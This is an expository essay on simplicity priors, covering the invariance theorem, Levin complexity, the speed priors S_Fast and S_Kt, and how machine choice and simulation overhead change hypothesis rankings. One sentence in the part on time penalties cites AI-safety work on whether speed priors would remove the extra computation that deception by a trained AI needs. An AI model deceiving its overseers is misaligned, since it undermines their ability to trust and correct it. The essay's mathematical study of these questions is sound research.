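# How much time-bounded simplicity priors depend on the reference machine

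## Simplicity priors and the choice of reference machine

A simplicity prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence arrives, giving simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. It is a quantitative version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest account that fits the facts. Assigning these probabilities requires a measure of simplicity. The best-known measure comes from the theory of computation, where a hypothesis is simple if a short computer program can generate its predictions. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at this idea in the 1960s.

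The length of a program depends on its language, and a task that takes ten characters in one language may take a thousand in another. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer produce it, and already discussed how much the results depend on the choice of computer. The standard reply is a theorem that switching languages changes every program length by at most a constant. The theorem is correct, but the constant may exceed the differences in simplicity that people want to argue from, and the proof doesn't account for running time.

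### Programs, universal machines and Kolmogorov complexity

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, in which a finite table of rules controls a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing symbols. Here, a machine is anything that takes a string of bits, called the program, and either halts with an output or runs forever. U(p) = x means that machine U outputs x when given program p.

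A universal machine U can simulate any other machine V. For each V, there is a fixed prefix of bits i, called an interpreter, such that U(iq) = V(q) for every program q. For example, a laptop's processor has no Python instructions, so it runs an interpreter that takes the Python program as data.

The condition about prefixes matters because without it, there may be no constant limit on how much longer a program gets when one machine simulates another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes a machine that can simulate every other but accepts the simulated program only in unary, as a row of ones, so a 20-bit program becomes more than a million ones. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) separates three senses of "universal" and reserves the word for the strictest, which requires the interpreter prefix. The rest of this discussion follows that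 usage.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x on a reference machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program p with U(p) = x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of coin flips almost always has high complexity, because few strings have short programs. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than the string.

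The same string can have a short program on one machine and only long ones on another. Let r be a record of 1,000 coin flips. On an ordinary machine U, the shortest program for r is essentially "print" followed by r itself, which takes a little over 1,000 bits. A second machine V is U with one added instruction: if a program starts with 0, V outputs r and halts, and if it starts with 1, V runs the rest as a U-program. The complexity of r on V is 1 bit, and the complexity of every other string is exactly one bit higher than on U. V is contrived, but practical languages differ in the same way on a smaller scale. Some have a sorting routine or a table of character codes built in, while others require the programmer to write it out.

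### The Solomonoff prior

Suppose someone feeds U a stream of random bits, one coin flip at a time. The Solomonoff prior M_U(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of length |p| turns up with probability 2^−|p|, so

M_U(x) = the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that make U output something beginning with x,

where p stops at the last bit that U needs in order to produce x. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. To predict, divide: after seeing x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M_U(x1)/M_U(x).

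Solomonoff's first version of this sum is infinite, as Bédard explains. If any string can serve as a program, then some prefix makes U print x and ignore whatever follows. Every continuation of that prefix is also a program for x. There are 2^n continuations of length n, each with a weight proportional to 2^−n, so every length adds the same amount to the sum. Leonid Levin and Chaitin fixed this in the 1970s by requiring programs to be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can determine from the program itself where it ends. This means no program is the beginning of another, so the sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, a standard result on codes. K below always refers to self-delimiting programs.

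The prior can also be written as a weighted average over hypotheses. Each hypothesis h is a computable rule that gives probabilities for the next observation, and its usual weight is 2^−K_U(h), where K_U(h) is the length of the shortest program for that rule. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents a theorem that random programs and weighted averages yield the same family of priors. For an individual string x, M_U(x) includes contributions from longer programs as well as the shortest one, and Sterkenburg notes that it does not match the length of the shortest program, even up to a constant.

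### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V there are constants c_U and c_V such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_U and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_V.

For the proof, let i be the interpreter that lets U run V-programs, and let c_U be its length. Let q be the shortest V-program for x, which has length K_V(x). The combined program iq makes U output x and has length c_U + K_V(x). The shortest U-program for x cannot be longer than that, which gives the first inequality. Swapping the two machines gives the second. Each interpreter works for every program, so neither constant depends on x.

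According to Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff found the result independently, though Solomonoff gave only an informal argument for it. They describe the constant concretely as the length of a program in one language, such as LISP, that interprets the other. In the coin-flip example, the two constants differ greatly. V runs U-programs with one extra bit, the leading 1, so c_V = 1. An interpreter in the other direction has to contain the whole record r, so c_U is a little over 1,000.

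The argument carries over to priors almost word for word. Take any V-program q that contributes 2^−|q| to M_V(x). On U, the program iq produces the same output and contributes 2^−(c_U + |q|), which is 2^−c_U times as much. Adding up over all such q,

M_U(x) ≥ 2^−c_U · M_V(x).

The sign is ≥ because U also has programs for x that do not begin with i. Young derives this bound and then takes logarithms. −log₂ M_U(x) is the prior's total log loss on x in bits, which grows whenever the prior gives an observed symbol a probability below 1. So on any sequence, of any length and from any source, the total log loss under U is at most c_U bits more than under V.

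### What the theorem secures for prediction

Suppose that the data are a fixed infinite sequence that some program can print, and that the shortest such program on U is K bits long. Random bits produce that program with probability 2^−K, so M_U gives every initial stretch of the sequence at least that much probability, and the total log loss never exceeds K bits. Suppose also that a predictor always guesses the next bit to which M_U assigns the higher probability. When the guess is wrong, the true bit had probability at most one half, which adds at least one bit to the loss. The predictor therefore makes at most K wrong guesses over the whole sequence. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this bound and infers that a change of machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Strictly, the invariance theorem shows only that the upper bound on errors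 changes by at most a constant. If K is 650 on U and an interpreter that runs U's programs on V takes 200 bits, then the bound is 650 wrong guesses on U and at most 850 on V.

Most data contain some randomness, so suppose the source is a probability distribution μ that a program can compute. Sterkenburg gives the general result that, with probability 1, the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities under μ. This again follows from a bound of the form "at least a constant times". Because μ is one of the hypotheses in the weighted average, the prior gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it, so it never rules out anything that may happen. The fraction depends on the machine, but it is greater than zero on every universal machine. Two people with different reference machines who watch the same computable source will therefore converge to the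 same predictions.

This strong guarantee is the main reason many people regard the choice of machine as a detail. It has two limits. One is that it assumes a computable source. Sterkenburg points out that for every pair of universal priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

The other limit is that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero, since a constant of 500 bits spread over a million symbols is only 0.0005 bits each. But if we choose the machines after fixing the sequence, the difference in complexity can be, in Sterkenburg's words, "literally anything". The construction that gives the record r a complexity of 1 bit on V and over 1,000 on U would also work for a record of a million coin flips. A hypothesis is a single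 finite object, so we can learn little about it from a long-run bound.

### When a ranking of two hypotheses survives a change of machine

Many arguments from simplicity compare two hypotheses, g and h, and conclude that g is more probable because it is simpler. These arguments don't concern total error over a long run. Data can reverse the conclusion if g and h make different predictions. If h starts 250 bits behind g, it catches up after 250 binary observations that h predicted with certainty and to which g gave probability 1/2 each. But if g and h fit all the available data equally well, the odds between them remain the prior odds.

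Say that g is simpler by d bits on U, so that K_U(h) − K_U(g) = d and the prior odds are 2^d to 1 in favour of g. On V, the invariance theorem allows g to become longer by as much as c_V, because K_V(g) ≤ K_U(g) + c_V. It also allows h to become shorter by as much as c_U, because K_V(h) ≥ K_U(h) − c_U. Subtracting the first from the second,

K_V(h) − K_V(g) ≥ d − (c_U + c_V).

The right-hand side is positive only when d is greater than c_U + c_V, in which case g is simpler on both machines. Below that threshold, the theorem allows either order. The two constants add because changing machines can make g more complex and h simpler at the same time.

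If the interpreters are 300 bits (c_U) and 200 bits (c_V) long, the threshold is 500 bits. The table shows the values the complexities can take on V.

| Hypothesis | Complexity on U | Possible range on V |
|---|---|---|
| g | 400 | 100 to 600 |
| h, 250 bits longer than g on U | 650 | 350 to 850 |
| h, 600 bits longer than g on U | 1,000 | 700 to 1,200 |

If g is 250 bits shorter than h on U, its prior odds over h are an overwhelming 2^250 to 1. On V, g could be 600 bits long and h 350, which would make the odds 2^250 to 1 in favor of h. If g's lead on U is 600 bits, g is at most 600 bits long on V and h is at least 700, so g still leads by at least 100 bits.

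Such reversals do occur. On the ordinary machine U of the coin-flip example, a string s with a 400-bit program is about 600 bits simpler than r. On V, s takes 401 bits and r takes 1, so r is simpler by 400 bits. The reversal is possible because the 600-bit difference on U is less than the sum of the constants, which is just over 1,000 bits.

The threshold is a worst case, and the difference in description length between a particular pair of hypotheses may change much less than the constants permit. If g and h use the same operations and differ only in a small detail, a new language will tend to lengthen or shorten both descriptions together. The invariance theorem does not establish this, so showing it requires examining the two machines and the two hypotheses.

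The size of the constants therefore matters. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, a translation of his 1965 paper), Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constants without "explicit arbitrariness". He supposed, without a calculation, that the "reasonable" choices would still give estimates that differ by hundreds of bits and not by tens of thousands. His example was the text of *War and Peace*, whose complexity he thought practically unique, which is fair for a novel. Guessing experiments at his department in Moscow put the information in literary Russian at roughly one bit per letter, so a book of some three million letters contains about three million bits, and a discrepancy of 300 bits is one part in ten thousand. But he intended the measure only for large objects, and wrote that it was meaningless to ask how much information the string 0110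 conveys about 1100.

Hundreds of bits is a large difference when comparing hypotheses. Nearly everyone would regard a law of nature as simpler than the same law with an exception on one named day of this century. A century has about 36,500 days, so naming the day takes some 15 bits, and stating the exception takes a few more. A lead of 20 or 30 bits is far below the several hundred needed for the invariance theorem by itself to guarantee that the plain law stays simpler on every machine Kolmogorov would have called reasonable. Dismissing a machine as perverse because it has that very day built in requires some account of which machines are natural. Requiring short interpreters on an agreed machine only "pushes the choice" back to that machine, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) puts it.

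### Why the question arises for AI, and where time comes in

Some arguments about AI use simplicity to predict which goals training will produce. Many different goals could lead a system to behave equally well in training, and these arguments hold that the simplest is the most likely result. Because the training data can't distinguish between these goals, the outcome depends entirely on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one of two equally good fits. Some research, which Young cites and tries to extend, models large language models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg doubts that this description is very informative, because for any computable learning method there is some universal machine, with some finite limits on its resources, for which the method counts as an approximation. Drawing a conclusion about goals would require knowing which machine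 that is.

Real learners also have limited computing time, which the theory so far leaves out. No program can compute K in general, since a search for the shortest program runs into candidates that may never halt, and practical approximations cut the search off after some number of steps. Kolmogorov himself called this omission the "one important disadvantage" of his definition. He observed that some objects have very short programs that produce them only after computations of "thoroughly unreal duration", and he planned to study how the necessary length of a program depends on the time it is allowed. Once a prior penalises running time, the invariance proof no longer works as it stands, because it counts the bits needed to write an interpreter but not the time needed to run it.

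## Three ways to penalise running time

A prior that penalises running time loses some of the invariance theorem's protection, but it can be easier to compute and more realistic about learners. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. If slow programs count for less, a computer can run the candidates for a while and then stop, because the unfinished ones have little weight left to add. The penalty is also more realistic because a program that needs a billion years for one prediction is a poor model of anything a brain or a neural network could have learned, however short the program is. Speed penalties have also attracted interest in AI safety, where *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) discusses whether they would eliminate the extra computation that deception needs.

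To see how the constructions differ, suppose exactly two programs print a string x on the reference machine U. Program A is 10 bits long and finds x by a search that takes 2^20 steps, about a million. Program B is 20 bits long, because it contains most of the result of that search, and takes 2^5 = 32 steps. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so A contributes 2^−10 to x's prior weight and B contributes 2^−20, 1,024 times less.

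### A hard limit

The time-limited complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x within t steps. In the example, K^t(x) is 20 when t is at least 32 but less than 2^20, because only B finishes in time. From 2^20 steps onwards it is 10, the same as K(x). As t increases, K^t(x) never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x).

K^t can be computed by brute force, by running every program up to some length for t steps and discarding those that haven't finished. But there are about 2^101 programs of up to 100 bits, and cryptographers have good reason to hope that no shortcut exists. A secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short key into a long string that looks like coin flips. The generator and key together form a short, fast program for that string, so anyone who could compute K^t efficiently could tell the string from real coin flips and break the generator. *Learning,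 Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the research on how hard such complexity measures are to compute.

A hard time limit also yields a prior, the distribution of U's outputs when it is given t random bits and stopped after t steps. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) proves a strong guarantee for a prior of this type. If some K-bit program can sample a source within a fixed time limit, the prior gives every string at least 2^−(K + 2 log₂ K + c) times the probability that the source gives it, where c is a constant. If K is 650, the prior's log loss exceeds the source's by at most 669 bits plus c, no matter how long the data are. This is very close to Solomonoff's guarantee, and a computer can draw samples from the prior in time polynomial in the limit.

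The drawback of a fixed limit t is that somebody has to choose it, and a program that needs t + 1 steps gets no weight. Vladimir Vovk proposed a predictor with fixed limits of this kind in 1989. It runs in polynomial time, but it always fails to predict some slightly slower polynomial-time sources.

### Levin complexity and the search behind it

Leonid Levin replaced the limit with a price. The Levin complexity of x is

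Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that output x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. The notation is unfortunate. In K^t, the t is a number that somebody has to choose, while in Kt it is only part of the name. Under Kt, doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Program A costs 10 + 20 = 30 and program B costs 20 + 5 = 25, so Kt(x) = 25.

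The logarithm comes from Levin search, a procedure that solves any problem whose answers are easy to check. *Universal Search* (2003) explains a simple version with the example of factoring a large number. The search lists all programs and spends half its computing time on the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, until one of them outputs a factor. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, the search takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program alone. This multiplier is the same for every number to be factored, so the search is the best factoring algorithm up to a constant, but that constant is 2^300 if the fastest program is number 300 on the list.

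Levin's own version gives each program p a share 2^−|p| of the total time. After T steps in total, p has run for T · 2^−|p| steps, so if it needs t steps, it finishes when T = 2^|p| · t. The base-2 logarithm of this T is |p| + log₂ t. Up to rounding, Kt(x) is therefore the logarithm of the time Levin search takes to find x. Adding one bit to a program halves its share of the time, which delays the result as much as doubling its running time would.

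Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the exponential dependence on program length could be made polynomial. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplier to 5 for problems where a proof certifies the fast program and its time bound, but his method adds a constant that he called tremendous. He also warned that notation that hides constants can be "severely misleading".

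One bit per doubling is a natural rate for a search, but others are possible. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) describes Eric Allender's measure KT, which adds to the program's length the time it needs to produce any one requested bit of x. A million steps then add a million bits instead of about 20.

### FAST, phase by phase

Kt depends only on the program for x with the lowest combined penalty for length and running time. A speed prior adds up contributions from all programs for x, as the Solomonoff prior does. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where he asked which prior over possible histories of the universe would be reasonable if a computer were generating them all. He later wrote a separate paper on the idea, *The Speed Prior* (2002). He started from FAST, a variant of Levin search that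 prints the output of every program instead of searching for a particular result.

FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length at most i for 2^(i−|p|) steps, starting each from the beginning. In phase 3, for example, it runs each one-bit program for four steps, each two-bit program for two and each three-bit program for one. Each new phase doubles the number of steps for every program in the previous phase and adds programs that are one bit longer.

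Program B needs 32 steps. It gets only 2^4 = 16 in phase 24, but in phase 25 it gets 32 and prints x. Program A gets 2^15 steps in phase 25, about 3 per cent of what it needs, and first finishes in phase 30. These phase numbers are the programs' Levin costs, 25 for B and 30 for A. In general, p finishes in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t is at most i.

Because the programs are self-delimiting, their shares 2^−|p| add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps of program execution. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. Schmidhuber postulated that the total prior probability of everything FAST can't compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. He therefore gave phase i a weight of 2^−i, half that of the previous phase.

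### S_Fast and S_Kt

Within a phase, S_Fast weights programs by length in the usual way:

S_Fast(x) = the sum over phases i of 2^−i times (the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that output x in phase i).

As with the Solomonoff prior, a program counts towards x if its output begins with x. A program that finishes in one phase also finishes in every later phase, so program A contributes 2^−10 · (2^−30 + 2^−31 + ...) = 2^−39. Program B contributes 2^−20 · (2^−25 + 2^−26 + ...) = 2^−44.

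The same calculation works for any program. If p first finishes in phase i, its contributions add up to 2 · 2^−i · 2^−|p|. Since i is |p| + log₂ t rounded up, 2^−i lies between half of 2^−|p|/t and the whole of it. Therefore, up to a factor of at most 2,

S_Fast(x) = the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x) over all programs p for x.

Length counts twice here. It delays the phase in which the program finishes, and then it lowers the program's weight within the phase. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant, S_Kt, that counts it once:

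S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−|p|/t(p, x) over all programs p for x.

Each term is 2 to the power of minus the program's Levin cost. In the example, A contributes 2^−30 and B contributes 2^−25.

| | Program A | Program B | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 bits | 20 bits | |
| Running time | 2^20 steps | 2^5 steps | |
| Solomonoff prior | 2^−10 | 2^−20 | A, by 1,024 |
| Hard limit of 1,000 steps | 0 | 2^−20 | B |
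| S_Kt | 2^−30 | 2^−25 | B, by 32 |
| S_Fast | 2^−39 | 2^−44 | A, by 32 |

The two speed priors use the same machine but differ on which program is the more likely source of x. A is 10 bits shorter than the other program and 2^15 times slower. Under S_Kt, a saving of 10 bits makes up for a slowdown of at most 2^10, so the other program is more likely. Under S_Fast, the same saving makes up for a slowdown of up to 2^20, so A is more likely. Despite its name, S_Fast gives more weight to short, slow programs relative to longer, faster ones than S_Kt does.

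Schmidhuber also gave a procedure for sampling from S_Fast, which shows where the double penalty comes from. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, it sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs U, tossing the coin again whenever U needs another bit of program, and halves the budget each time. A program p comes up with probability 2^−|p|, and the initial budget must still cover t steps after |p| halvings, which has a probability of about 2^−|p|/t. Without the halving, the second probability is about 1/t, so the procedure samples S_Kt, up to a constant factor.

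### What becomes of slow programs

Filan, Leike and Hutter proved that S_Kt has the two properties for which S_Fast was called a speed prior. One is Schmidhuber's postulate, which limits the total probability of all the strings that no program can print within t steps. Every program for such a string runs for more than t steps, so its weight is less than 2^−|p|/t. The terms 2^−|p| add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 1/t. For example, all the strings that take more than a million steps to compute have a total probability of at most one millionth. Schmidhuber applied the equivalent property of S_Fast to cosmology, and inferred that the universe has a probability of at most 2^−n of lasting 2^n times as long as it has lasted so far.

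The other property concerns different programs for one infinite sequence. Suppose that some program p prints the first n bits within f(n) steps, and that g(n)/f(n) increases without limit. As n grows, the share of the total weight held by programs that take at least g(n) steps goes to zero, because their combined weight is at most 1/g(n), while p alone has weight at least 2^−|p|/f(n).

The proof applies only when the slowdown is unbounded. A program that is always a thousand times slower loses about 10 bits, however long the sequence gets. Even an unbounded slowdown may matter only for extremely long sequences. Suppose one program prints n bits in n² steps and another, 300 bits longer, does it in n steps. Under S_Kt, the slow program has 2^300/n times the weight of the fast one, so it has more weight until the sequence is 2^300 (about 10^90) bits long. Under S_Fast, it has more weight until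 the sequence is 2^600 bits long. For any amount of data a real learner could see, the slow program far outweighs the fast one under both priors.

### How well speed priors predict

A predictor using the Solomonoff prior makes at most 650 wrong guesses on a sequence whose shortest program is 650 bits long. S_Kt gives the same program a weight of 2^−650/t, where t is the program's running time, which grows as it prints more of the sequence. If printing n bits takes n² steps, the bound becomes 650 + 2 log₂ n, or about 690 wrong guesses after a million bits. S_Fast counts the program length twice, so its bound at that point is about 1,340. With either S_Kt or S_Fast, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically on any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time.

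For random sources, Filan and colleagues proved a bound for S_Kt only. It covers every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss, over n predictions, of an ideal predictor that knows the source. A predictor that uses S_Kt loses at most

2D + 2√(L · D)

more than that, where D grows no faster than log n. Solomonoff's prior satisfies a bound of the same form in which D never exceeds a constant, roughly the length of the program for the source. The logarithm is a modest price. The excess loss grows no faster than √(n log n), so the excess per prediction still shrinks to zero.

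The proof fails for S_Fast because S_Fast counts program length twice. When the source is random, no single program prints the data, so the proof builds one for each possible string x. Each program combines a description of the source, whose probabilities are μ, with about −log₂ μ(x) further bits that identify x. Under S_Kt, these programs give x a weight of at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial. Under S_Fast, this lower bound falls to μ(x)² divided by a polynomial. For n fair coin flips, that allows an excess log loss of n bits, so the bound is useless.

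Filan and colleagues suspected that S_Fast's predictions are bad, but the failed proof doesn't show this. They left the question open, and no later work seems to have settled it. If the weights behaved like μ(x)², S_Fast would exaggerate every bias. For a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time, it would give heads odds of 0.49 to 0.09, or a probability of about 84 per cent.

### What the priors cost to compute

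S_Fast and S_Kt are both computable to any desired accuracy by running enough phases of FAST. Computing S_Fast takes time exponential in the length of the string. After k phases, the remaining phases have a total weight of at most 2^−k, and an n-bit string has a weight of at least about 2^−2n, so about 2n phases are enough. The known method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time. A long program that stops as soon as U has read it has almost no time penalty, and there are so many such programs that the bound on the weight remaining after k phases is only about 2/k. The method therefore needs roughly 2^n phases. For a 20-bit string, ignoring smaller factors, this is about 2^40 steps for S_Fast and 2^1,000,000 for S_Kt.

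Filan and colleagues also showed that no polynomial-time program can approximate either prior closely on all strings. If one could, a polynomial-time program could also generate a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what the approximation predicts. The predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on any sequence with a polynomial-time program, but it would get every bit of this one wrong. Prediction is faster when the sequence does have a polynomial-time program, taking polynomial time with S_Fast and exponential time with S_Kt, which has the better guarantee. Neither prior would be of much use as a practical method, so realism about learners is the better reason to study them.

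More recent work on efficient prediction has mostly used hard limits. Goldberg and colleagues present a theorem that a predictor could learn, in polynomial time, every source that has a short, fast program, provided that some efficient algorithm can tell strings with low K^t from strings with high K. Such an algorithm would also rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and which most cryptography depends on. *Learning with Simulators* needs no such condition for a related task, in which a time-limited source generates the questions and the learner predicts yes-or-no answers. For a source of K bits, however, its efficient algorithm has an error bound that grows roughly as 2^K. An exponential-time algorithm reduces the bound to a multiple of K. Conditioning the prior directly on past data is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions, so it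 does not provide an efficient alternative.

### What each construction assumes about the machine

All these definitions count steps on U, so they depend on what U can do in one step. For K^t, Goldberg and colleagues fix a "time-efficient universal machine" that receives the time limit as part of its input. Levin search and FAST also need switching between programs to be fast. Schmidhuber assumes that each step of FAST takes a constant number of the machine's elementary operations, and notes that a Turing machine switching between many programs may waste time moving its head across their stored data. Hutter assumes that the machine can schedule and abort programs with no loss of speed. He measures every program on the same machine, partly because, by a standard theorem, a Turing machine with a larger set of symbols can do the work of several steps in one.

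The proof of the loss bound for S_Kt describes the source by a machine built specially for it, which U has to simulate. To get the bound, Filan and colleagues also assume that the simulation overhead is at most polynomial, so that t steps on the special machine become at most some fixed power of t on U. If that power is 3, the running-time term in the bound is 3 log₂ t bits instead of log₂ t. Saying that D grows as log n leaves out this multiplier and the length of the interpreter.

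## What a change of machine does to each time-bounded prior

Suppose a program q prints x on machine V in t steps, and i is the interpreter that lets machine U run V-programs. Then iq prints x on U. It is c bits longer than q, where c is the length of i, and it takes f(t) steps, where f is the simulation overhead. How much of the invariance theorem still holds under a time penalty depends on how fast f grows.

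### What simulation costs in time

If U and V are Turing machines with the same number of tapes, f(t) can be a constant multiple of t. The interpreter keeps V's table of rules next to one of U's heads and moves it with the head. Looking up a rule and moving the table take a number of steps that depends on the table's size but not on t.

Fewer tapes make simulation slower. Suppose V has ten tapes and U has two. U can store V's tapes as ten parallel tracks on one tape, but V's heads move independently, while U's head reads all ten tracks at the same position. U therefore has to slide each track until the symbol V would read next is under the head. Sliding a track can take up to t steps, so simulating t steps of V can take about t² steps.

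Hennie and Stearns, in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, avoided most of this work by dividing each track into storage areas that double in size with distance from the head, and leaving room in each area for extra symbols. Most moves then disturb only the nearest areas. An area of size 2^i needs rearranging at most about once every 2^i steps, and rearranging it takes time proportional to 2^i, so the total time spent on each size of area is proportional to t. There are about log₂ t sizes, so the overall time is proportional to t log t. U's second tape provides space for copying.

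A one-tape machine can simulate t steps of a multitape machine in O(t²) steps, and Hennie and Stearns cite a proof that some tasks require quadratic time. Maass, in *Quadratic lower bounds for deterministic and nondeterministic one-tape Turing machines*, proved quadratic lower bounds even for machines with a separate input tape.

Ordinary computers are closer to random-access machines, which can go straight to any numbered memory cell. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) simulates one on a Turing machine that keeps a list of addresses and their contents on a tape and scans the list for every instruction. The overhead depends on how we count the random-access machine's steps. If an instruction counts as more steps when it handles longer numbers, the list stays within a constant multiple of t in length, and the simulation takes about t² steps. If every instruction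 counts as one step, repeated doubling can produce numbers with t digits, so the list can grow to t² symbols and the simulation takes about t³ steps.

The reverse simulation takes much less time. A random-access machine can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t log t time when operations on longer numbers are counted as taking longer. Katajainen, van Leeuwen and Penttonen (1988) reduced the slowdown to nearly a constant factor in *Fast simulation of Turing machines by random access machines*. Cook and Reckhow also showed that the running times of random-access machines with a fixed program and those that store their program in memory differ by only a constant factor.

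| V, whose programs we run | U, which runs the interpreter | Overhead, up to a constant factor | Added to log₂ t when t = 2^40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number of tapes | Same number of tapes | t | 0 |
| Many tapes | Two tapes | t log t | 5.3 |
| Many tapes | One tape | t² | 40 |
| Random access, longer numbers cost more | Many tapes | t² | 40 |
| Random access, one step per instruction | Many tapes | t³ | 80 |

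A constant factor a adds another log₂ a to the last column.

### Levin complexity

Let q be the V-program for x with the lowest Levin cost, so that |q| + log₂ t = Kt_V(x). The Levin cost of iq on U is |q| + c + log₂ f(t), and Kt_U(x) can't be higher than that. If f(t) is at most a·t, then

Kt_U(x) ≤ Kt_V(x) + c + log₂ a.

The invariance theorem survives, with a larger constant. A simulation that is a thousand times slower adds 10 bits.

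If f(t) is at most a·t·log₂ t, then

Kt_U(x) ≤ Kt_V(x) + c + log₂ a + log₂ log₂ t.

The last term depends on x, but it is small. Every n-bit string has a program that contains the string and prints it, with a Levin cost of n plus a multiple of log₂ n. The best program's Levin cost is no higher, so log₂ t is at most about n, and log₂ log₂ t is at most about log₂ n. For a string of a million bits, this adds at most about 20 bits.

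If f(t) is at most a·t^k, then

Kt_U(x) ≤ |q| + k log₂ t + c + log₂ a ≤ k · Kt_V(x) + c + log₂ a.

This guarantees only that Levin complexity grows by no more than a factor of k, plus a constant. The growth is close to that factor when running time accounts for most of the Levin complexity. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) gives the example of a known method that finds an n-bit prime in about 2^(n/2) steps. Its program needs only a multiple of log₂ n bits, mostly to specify n, so the prime's Levin complexity is at most about n/2. If a change of machine squared the running time, that figure would rise to about n, which is no better than writing the prime out in full. For a 1,000-bit prime, the program would lose its entire advantage of nearly 500 bits.

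The guarantee for rankings weakens too. With constant-factor overheads, two hypotheses keep their order under Kt if the gap between their Kt values exceeds the combined length of the two interpreters, as under K, plus the logarithms of the two slowdown factors. A move from many tapes to one can double the Kt of the simpler hypothesis while leaving the other's unchanged. The order is then guaranteed only if the second hypothesis has more than twice the Kt of the first, plus constants.

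### Two hypotheses on four machines

Suppose hypotheses g and h both fit all the data so far. On V, the best program for g has 100 bits and takes 2^40 steps, and the best program for h has 120 bits and takes 2^15 steps. Without a time penalty, the prior favors g by 20 bits. The table gives their Levin costs on V and on three other machines, assuming that neither hypothesis has a better program on the new machine. The costs exclude the interpreter and any constant factor, which add the same amount to both.

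| Machine | Steps for g | Steps for h | Cost of g | Cost of h | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2^40 | 2^15 | 140 | 135 | h, by 5 |
| Overhead t log t | 2^45.3 | 2^18.9 | 145.3 | 138.9 | h, by 6.4 |
| Overhead t² | 2^80 | 2^30 | 180 | 150 | h, by 30 |
| V with a fast operation for g | 2^10 | 2^15 | 110 | 135 | g, by 25 |

An overhead of t log t hardly matters. But squaring the running time adds 40 bits to g and only 15 to h, so the odds in favour of h under S_Kt rise from 32:1 to about 10^9:1.

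In the last row, g spends nearly all its time on one operation that takes 2^30 steps, which it repeats about a thousand times. The new machine is V with an added instruction that performs this operation in a single step. The two machines are very close by the standards of the invariance theorem. The interpreter that lets V run the new machine's programs mainly needs a routine for the operation, which takes up less than 100 bits, since it is part of g. The time overhead is a constant factor of 2^30. Its logarithm is 30 bits, so the comparison moves by exactly 30 bits, from a lead of 5 for h to a lead of 25 for g. Adding such an instruction is realistic, since processors have special instructions for encryption and for multiplying matrices.

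### Speed priors

For a speed prior, the same reasoning applies to every program for x. Write S_V(x) and S_U(x) for S_Kt measured on the two machines. A V-program q contributes 2^−|q|/t to S_V(x). If the overhead is at most a·t, iq contributes at least 2^−(c + |q|)/(a·t) to S_U(x). Adding up over all q,

S_U(x) ≥ (2^−c / a) · S_V(x).

This bound has the same form as the one for the Solomonoff prior, and limits the extra log loss to c + log₂ a bits on any data. For S_Fast, the corresponding fraction is 2^−2c / a, up to a small constant factor, because program length enters S_Fast twice. A 200-bit interpreter can therefore add 400 bits to the log loss.

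When f grows faster than t, no single fraction works for programs of every speed. With an overhead of t log t, each program's fraction must be divided by a further log₂ t. For a string of n bits, programs that take more than 2^(2n) steps have almost no weight compared with the program that contains the whole string, so dividing by about 2n is enough. This adds about log₂ n + 1 bits to the log loss.

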